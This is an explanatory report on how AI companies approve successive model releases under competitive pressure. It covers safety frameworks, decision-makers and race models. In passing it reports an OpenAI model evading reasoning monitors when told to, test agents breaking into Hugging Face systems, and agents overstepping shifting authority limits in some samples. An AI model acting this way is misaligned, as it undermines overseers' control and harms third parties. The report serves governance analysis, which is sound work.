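# How AI companies approve successive model releases under competitive pressure

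## What is a release sign-off, and why do successive releases matter?

A release sign-off is the approval that people with authority in an AI company give before the company makes a model available. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models and sell access to them through chat products or through an interface (an API) that other firms use to build their own software. Before each release, somebody has to judge whether the model is safe enough, and that person usually works for the company that hopes to earn money from it. Somebody soon has to make that judgement again, because a company may release a new model, a smaller version of it and a new product built on it within a single month.

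Most of the rules for this decision are in a company's *frontier safety framework*, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day.) METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and Cohere's includes neither.

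Most of these documents rely on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger *safeguards*. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering out misuse, monitoring, and security against theft. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the *residual risk*, and a sign-off amounts to a judgement that it is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework in May as its account of how it meets new laws in California and the European Union.

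The scale of harm that counts varies, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still the basis of its safety decisions, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's 2026 legal document also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

### One model from training to general release

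GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient model to follow because the company dated many of the steps. Most of the account comes from OpenAI itself.

A company can withhold approval while a model is still in training. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds in each area of danger. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified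 what safeguards would suffice for a Critical model, and the framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had.

Astra triggered that rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Separately, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the incident, including some of Astra's. It then held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the main one on 28 August, once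 new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was therefore writing at least part of its standard for Critical models when it already had a model that might be one.

The next stage is *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two barriers. Astra models had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its instructions and permissions, before staff could use them. They then went through a period of restricted use before the company made them more widely available to staff as coding agents. Automated monitors also watched the model's actions and sent alerts, and the person who answered an alert could stop that particular job.

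Meanwhile, evaluators test what the model can do. The *testing window* is the time they have with it before the release decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, automated tests come first, and their results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study.

Test scores alone rarely settle which risk level a model should get. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training had included some of the material. OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra's best success rate was 31.5%. In assessments by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, reported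 more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who gave most weight to Irregular's findings might have argued for a High designation, but OpenAI took the more cautious view and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

OpenAI can still release a model after a Critical finding, but the discussion turns to whether the safeguards are sufficient. The advisory group again has three options. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other measures or narrower conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision.

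At this stage, the evidence for Astra was better than for earlier models but still left gaps. On OpenAI's set of "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model out of its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only filters and account monitoring could catch the other 8.5%. One safeguard had also grown weaker. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from release day, reported that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to try, but that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Leadership judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model with this known weakness, which is an example of residual risk.

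OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days". The most advanced cybersecurity functions went to a small group of testers. Each time the company widens access, it has another chance to stop, and stopping is easier than before because it has seen how the first users fared, although it may not have seen much in a few days.

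OpenAI also published the *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results, on the day of release. The card is a public version of the evidence. The advisory group and the leadership worked from an internal safeguards report, which contains details that OpenAI withholds because attackers could use them. Within four weeks, OpenAI had revised the card to clarify how its alignment tests related to Astra's training, add to the tests' stated limitations, and correct a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

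### Four kinds of release

Astra was a new model, the clearest case for a full review. Much of what companies release is less than a new model, and the amount of review varies accordingly. The table shows what review applies under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Kind of release | What changes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | The model itself, usually with new abilities | Full review whenever the company plans to release it externally |
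| Update to an existing model, or a smaller model derived from it | Some abilities, often slightly | Full review if abilities rise by an unexpectedly significant amount |
| Wider access to an existing model | Who can use it, with which features and limits | New review if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Open-weight release | Anyone can download the model and alter it | The same test as for wider access; OpenAI names weight release as an example of a significant change |

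The rule behind all four rows is that a release needs review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. This is sensible to a point, because repeating months of work for a trivial update would take people away from testing something new, and OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few new safeguards. But nobody can know whether an update has brought an unexpected jump in ability without testing it. The Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this problem with "light touch" evaluations to find out whether more is necessary, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

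GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both launched in September 2026, were added to Astra's system card as an appendix on 22 September. The advisory group reviewed both models, but only GPT-6 Sol had to be tested for Critical biological ability. Luna was exempt because it had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of the easier biology tests.

A week later OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that handle email, calendars and other recurring work. Although the new product runs on the existing Astra model, OpenAI tested it further. In one test, the agents worked through a chain of tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing. Testers flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. They found no severe breaches. A review of Astra alone could have missed the overstepping, because it increases the longer an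 agent works.

Unlike other kinds of release, an open-weight release cannot be taken back. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. With a hosted model like Astra, the developer can tighten a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects a downloaded copy, which users can also retrain to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators, in its framework, to include such retraining in their tests if the company plans to release the weights. Other developers may have no comparable published rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an unrestricted open-weight release of 16 June 2026, and Z.ai was not among the twelve companies in METR's count.

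### How fast the releases come

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI published the analysis on 2 July 2026, so the count runs to about the end of June.

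These figures understate the number of sign-offs because they include only releases that took the lead. GPT-4 may have been an outlier, which would make everything after it look hectic by comparison. The Decoder acknowledges this possibility but also sees much fiercer competition, with smaller and more frequent jumps between leaders. The smaller jumps matter to a reviewer as much as the speed, because they make each new model look like a modest change from the last. These changes add up, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared.

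OpenAI's 2026 releases came even closer together later in the year. In February it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By early August it had GPT-5.6 Sol in service and was testing Astra. It then launched Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and dots on 29 September, three launches in 26 days. The first Critical model came about seven months after the first High one.

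OpenAI anticipated this problem in its 2025 framework, which gave more frequent deployment as a reason to rely on automated tests that it can repeat quickly, with slower expert studies from time to time to check them. Its later rules also reflect frequent releases. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report that European rules require for its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases models frequently will often qualify for this exception.

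Four weeks passed between OpenAI's first alarm over Astra and the model's release, more than half of the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index. A rival may take the lead while a firm spends that long on safeguards, and the people who sign off on releases know it. Does that knowledge affect their decisions? Does anyone add up the risks across successive releases, or does each review start afresh, using the previous model as its baseline? And do organisations in general tend to give too little weight to later harm when the gain from going ahead is immediate?

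## Who decides whether a model may be released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, or delegates the decision. The Safety Advisory Group advises beforehand, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide these roles differently, and xAI's published rules barely mention a decision-maker. The division of roles matters most when the safety staff want to wait and the executives want to launch.

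### OpenAI

OpenAI's rules for the decision are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached those thresholds, but it had not done so by 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical. No new version appears to have come out since.

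OpenAI's practice has moved beyond its 2025 framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI posted on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "may" take part in these decisions, but that wording does not require their involvement. The 2025 framework is still the document to consult on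 who makes the final decision.

The procedure starts with two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the automated test results and notes anything that should affect how a reader interprets them. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the advisers can recommend taking no further action. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each one, and the evidence that those safeguards work. It also estimates the remaining risk and states the limitations of its information.

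OpenAI's staff write both reports, although the advisers can ask for independent expert opinions. The company's first framework, from December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team for this kind of work, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The outlet admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

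Both accounts describe specialists who each cover one type of risk. Constantin concluded that no single team now understands all the risks together. Jain may be able to combine the specialists' findings herself, but the arrangement then depends heavily on one executive to notice, for example, that a model's cyber abilities make a weakness in its monitoring more serious.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But members also know that if they regularly oppose launches, they will need the goodwill of people who want to launch in order to be reappointed. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has dropped anyone for opposing launches.

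The group must also strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This discourages demands that are very disruptive but do little to reduce the risk. But it also means the safety advisers must consider the disruption to the company before leadership does, so leadership may receive a recommendation that is already a compromise.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The same person is responsible for providing the staff and money for safeguards. Under its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. A board member or regulator can later use this record to check whether leadership's reasons were good at the time.

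The framework has a fast track only for when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. OpenAI can then ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The framework offers the group no protection when a launch date is three days away. It sets no minimum time for the group to read a report, and leadership can decide without it because, as OpenAI puts it, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The rule is sensible because the group could otherwise block a release, without giving a reason, by never finishing its review. But it also allows leadership to go ahead when the group has asked for another week of tests.

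The Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI also gave it authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

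These powers are real, but the committee has to choose to use them, because the framework does not require its approval before a launch. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of the problem, take it seriously and act before the launch date. Much of what it knows comes from the executives whose decision it is checking.

OpenAI employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the advisers' recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so some of them could notice if leadership went against the advice. The public usually could not, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but does not promise to disclose the recommendation itself.

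Leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as a release. The chief executive therefore decides what the rules are as well as whether a model meets them. Changes to the 2026 governance framework require more review. OpenAI's legal department oversees them, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for oversight under European rules.

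### Anthropic

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, the fifth version that year, took effect on 8 July 2026. Much of the decision now depends on a Risk Report, which covers the safety of Anthropic's models at the time of publication, so one report can cover several models. The policy requires each report to explain whether the company believes that the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's test is wider because the company has to estimate both benefits and risks, and a large enough benefit can justify a risk that remains substantial.

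Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final determinations about capabilities and safeguards. They shared those determinations with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. That version also committed Anthropic to keeping the officer's post filled. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its 2026 policy as similar in purpose to the earlier ones.

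Requiring a second person's approval is a useful check if that person can refuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a more direct role in release decisions than OpenAI's advisers, because the 2025 rules made the officer one of the two people who had to make them. But the officer is still an insider. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who also had strong reasons to want its models to succeed.

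Trustees from outside the company have a stronger role in one case. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. This gives the trustees a veto, but it does not apply if Anthropic's executives conclude, without any comparison to rivals, that a model's risk is acceptable, even if the trustees would have thought the risk too high.

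Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 29 April, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The company must also brief the trustees regularly. Through an external review, the trustees can get an opinion that does not come from management, which OpenAI's published framework does not guarantee to its own board committee.

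Anthropic's policy requires external review only in rare cases. GovAI explains that under version 3.0 of the policy, an independent third party had to review a report if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. The current policy links "highly capable" to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automated research.

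Who decides hardly matters if a test gives a clear answer, but when one competent person could find the evidence reassuring and another could find it alarming, the outcome may depend on which of them decides. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not reached a threshold for automated AI research. It acknowledged, however, that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

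In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that third parties, rather than the developers themselves, should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research on a large scale, companies limit the ability of all insiders, including the chief executive, to bypass the rules for using models internally.

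### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

On paper, Google DeepMind has the clearest requirement for approval before release. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* allows a model that has reached a capability threshold to become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate. The bodies that review DeepMind's responses to dangerous capabilities include its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google, its parent company.

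This is more than advice, but it is not independent approval, because the councils are internal. The framework does not specify which council is "appropriate" for a particular release, or what happens if a council refuses and the chief executive disagrees. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating AI research, because such a model could be dangerous inside the company before any customer used it.

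Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 leaves the decision to "a leadership team". Research and product teams review the residual risk, with help from reviewers in other disciplines as needed, and the leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. Microsoft's procedure is subject to internal audit and board oversight.

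xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. A fixed number leaves executives less room to talk themselves into a launch, and outsiders can check it if the company publishes the results. But somebody still has to choose the test questions and decide what to do about a danger that they miss. The framework provided for "risk owners" to take responsibility for particular dangers, without specifying who could refuse a release.

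The table compares the published rules. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI follow their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can block | What the company publishes | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Specialist staff under the head of safety | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Chief executive or a designee | The board, by reversing the decision; its safety committee, by delaying a launch | System cards and reasons for major deployments | Safety review before internal use; the written framework covers only some internal systems |
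| Anthropic | Company staff, in Risk Reports | Outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Board and Trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | System cards and redacted Risk Reports | Risk Reports also deal with risks inside the company |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff, in a safety case | No separate adviser | An internal governance body | The same body | Model cards | Large-scale use of models that could accelerate AI research |
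| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from other disciplines, as needed | A leadership team | The same team | Model cards | Limits on staff access to high-risk models |
| Microsoft | Company staff | The staff who write the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers | Summary of abilities and risk rating | Tests begin during development |
| xAI | Company staff | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Model cards | Release conditions mainly concern deployed models |

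These are the written rules. In practice, a respected adviser may be able to stop a launch with an email, and a board with full formal authority may never use it.

### Advice, veto and review after the fact

A safety body has a veto if a launch must wait for its approval. If the launch can go ahead without that approval, the body only gives advice, however senior its members are. By this test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the Google DeepMind councils have a veto, although an internal one. OpenAI's board is in between, because a launch goes ahead unless the board acts in time to stop it.

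In a third arrangement, somebody reviews the decision after the company has made it. An executive who expects a serious review may take more care. A review can also limit the damage from a hosted model, but it is far less useful after an open-weight release or if the harm happens in the first few days.

Better advice may not persuade a chief executive to delay a risky release, because the company might not have to pay for all the harm a disaster causes. Suppose that a month's delay would cost a company $1 billion, and that a month of extra work on safeguards would remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $300 billion. On average the delay would prevent $3 billion of harm, three times what it costs. But the company could go bankrupt before paying for all the damage, or the victims might be unable to prove which model was involved. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the delay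 would save it an average of $0.3 billion, less than the $1 billion it costs, and a chief executive who looked only at the accounts would launch.

More generally, let *C* be the cost of delay, *p* the reduction in the chance of disaster from delaying, *H* the total harm a disaster would do, and *s* the company's share of that harm. Delay is worthwhile for everyone taken together if *pH* is greater than *C*, but it is worthwhile for the company only if *spH* is greater than *C*.

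Advisers can correct a mistaken estimate of *p*, but they cannot change *s*. If they convince the chief executive that the danger is 2% rather than 1%, the company's expected saving from a delay rises to $0.6 billion, still less than the delay would cost. They would have to raise the estimate above 3.3% to change the decision. Someone with a veto who counted the whole harm would choose the delay even at 1%.

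Real chief executives consider more than the accounts. They may care a great deal about the victims of a disaster, fear for their reputation or expect new regulation. OpenAI's leadership paused work on Astra in August, when it could not yet show that the model was Critical. The hypothetical example does not prove that executives choose badly, but it shows why better information may not be enough when the person who receives it is also responsible for revenue.

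An official who can veto a release but bears none of the cost of delay may instead be too cautious. Suppose the extra month would remove only a 0.1% chance of the same disaster. The delay would prevent $0.3 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion, but the official might still insist on it, because people will blame the official for a disaster but hardly for a late product. This is one of the better arguments for leaving the decision with the chief executive, who has to consider both the risk and the cost of delay.

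Another argument for letting the chief executive decide is that everybody knows whom to blame, whereas members of a committee can each claim that the others were satisfied. The chief executive can also combine information that no adviser has in full, such as whether the engineers could finish a new filter in a week or whether a narrower release would satisfy most customers. And a chief executive can stop a release as quickly as launch one, without waiting for a committee to meet.

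Each of these advantages depends on conditions that the companies only partly meet. A chief executive has full information only if subordinates pass on bad news, which is harder when they owe their jobs to the person receiving it. Holding a single decision-maker accountable requires someone else who can find out what the advice was and act on a bad decision. At OpenAI this is mainly the board, and the public cannot see whether leadership followed the recommendation.

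In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a culture would be difficult to prove from the release procedure alone. That same week OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, who get access to internal models, training data and staff. Their findings are to lead to public reports, but ITPro does not describe any power to stop a release. The evaluators may make it harder for leadership to overlook a danger or hide it from the public, but leadership can still decide that the danger is acceptable.

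## How does competition enter the decision?

Competition affects a release sign-off mainly by raising the cost of delay. A company that launches a month late may permanently lose customers to rivals, whereas without rivals it would still make most of its sales, only later. Rivals can also make a delay look pointless. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, executives may reason that a month of extra tests would protect nobody.

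Executives can respond to these pressures without being reckless. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when self-interested developers in a race would cut back on safety.

### The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

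A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the probability of that is 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1.

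Under the formula, a race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. Each team is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster, so it has less to lose by skimping on safety but gains as much from it as before.

Now suppose that every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is therefore secure as long as its safety level is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With full hostility (*e* = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 is secure only if its safety level is at most 0.3, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster.

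The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas, when *μ* is 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as differences in precautions.

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
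| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more hostility between teams raises the risk, and so does adding teams, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, an additional team can lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The researchers were surprised to find that having no information was always the safest condition. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. AI companies are closer to full information, since public benchmarks rank their released models within days. The typical lead at the top of Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks, which would correspond to a small *Δ*.

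However, the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level per team, whereas a company that loses the lead in September can try again in November. In the model, safety also never helps a team win, and a losing team's AI never does harm.

### When shared danger slows the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Although the firms care only about those profits, they sometimes hold back.

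Let *a* be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race, and let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If both firms advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at *ga*, so they give up (1 − *g*)*a* of growth. Both do better by holding back if the hazard from racing is greater than (1 − *g*)*a*. In a hypothetical case where racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety progresses at half of full speed, both firms should prefer to hold back if the hazard from racing exceeds 5% a year.

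Two firms may race even if both would prefer mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that when danger was low, racing was the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. When danger was high, only restraint could last. In between, either could last, so a firm that expected its rival to race would race too.

This qualifies the older model, because it shows that rivals may slow down out of self-interest. But they do so only when they believe the danger to themselves is large. Executives have no such reason to wait when a review puts the risk from the next AI model at a small fraction of a percent.

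The two models also differ on the effect of information. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so information only helps them judge how much safety they can give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep reacting to each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint was harder to sustain if firms could hide their progress until deployment, because a firm could then build a larger lead before its rival responded. Companies that release an AI model every few weeks are closer to this second case, since they can also keep reacting to each other. Much of what they could hide is in internal deployment, which public benchmarks don't cover.

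Both models assume that developers calculate well, but people may be more impulsive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

### An invented example of a delayed launch

An example with invented numbers illustrates how rivalry affects a single sign-off. If a firm releases its finished model today, there is a 2% chance of a severe failure, and every two weeks of further review halve that chance. A failure would cost the firm $2 billion and society $20 billion, including the firm's loss. Because the firm's rivals are strong, each week of delay costs it $40 million.

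Without further review, the firm's expected loss from a failure is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million. Two weeks of review would reduce that to $20 million but cost $80 million in delay. The table shows the sum of the expected loss and the cost of delay.

| Further review | Chance of severe failure | Firm's total, at $40m a week | Society's total, at $40m a week | Firm's total, at $8m a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
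| None | 2% | $40m | $400m | $40m |
| 2 weeks | 1% | $100m | $280m | $36m |
| 4 weeks | 0.5% | $170m | $260m | $42m |
| 6 weeks | 0.25% | $245m | $290m | $53m |

The firm releases the model immediately, even though it has judged the risk correctly and four weeks of review would be best for society. If weaker competition cut the cost of delay to $8 million a week, the firm would wait two weeks, but it would gain only $4 million. It would not wait at all if delay cost more than $10 million a week.

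Weaker rivalry therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the firm still bears only a tenth of the harm. If a week of delay also cost society just $8 million, society's best choice would be eight weeks of review, not two. If the firm had to pay for the whole $20 billion, it would choose the four weeks even under strong rivalry.

The example counts the firm's losses from delay as losses to society too. This overstates the case for a quick launch when customers buy from a competitor instead, because the competitor gains much of what the firm loses. On the other hand, the example assumes that review keeps halving the risk. If the third and fourth weeks of tests found nothing useful, society, like the firm, would prefer a shorter delay.

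### What a new model is worth to Anthropic

When Anthropic went public, it warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that work without them. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

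The sums are far larger than those in the example. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a delay reduced that revenue by 3%, the company would lose roughly $40 million a week. If the 80% share also held for that quarter, models under six months old brought in about $1 billion a week.

A late launch would not lose Anthropic that whole amount, because customers can keep using the previous model and some would buy the new one a month later. Revenue is also not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. But the company cannot reduce its costs much while it waits. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, many of its infrastructure costs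 are fixed while its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, so slow growth could leave it short of cash.

Older models also lose value quickly. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. The same article cited an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. A company that spends an extra two months on safeguards could therefore lose half its lead over free alternatives.

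Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reported that an earlier draft of the filing attributed customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models. In that draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". When releases overlap, a delay to one can hold up others, because the people fixing its safeguards are not available to work on the next.

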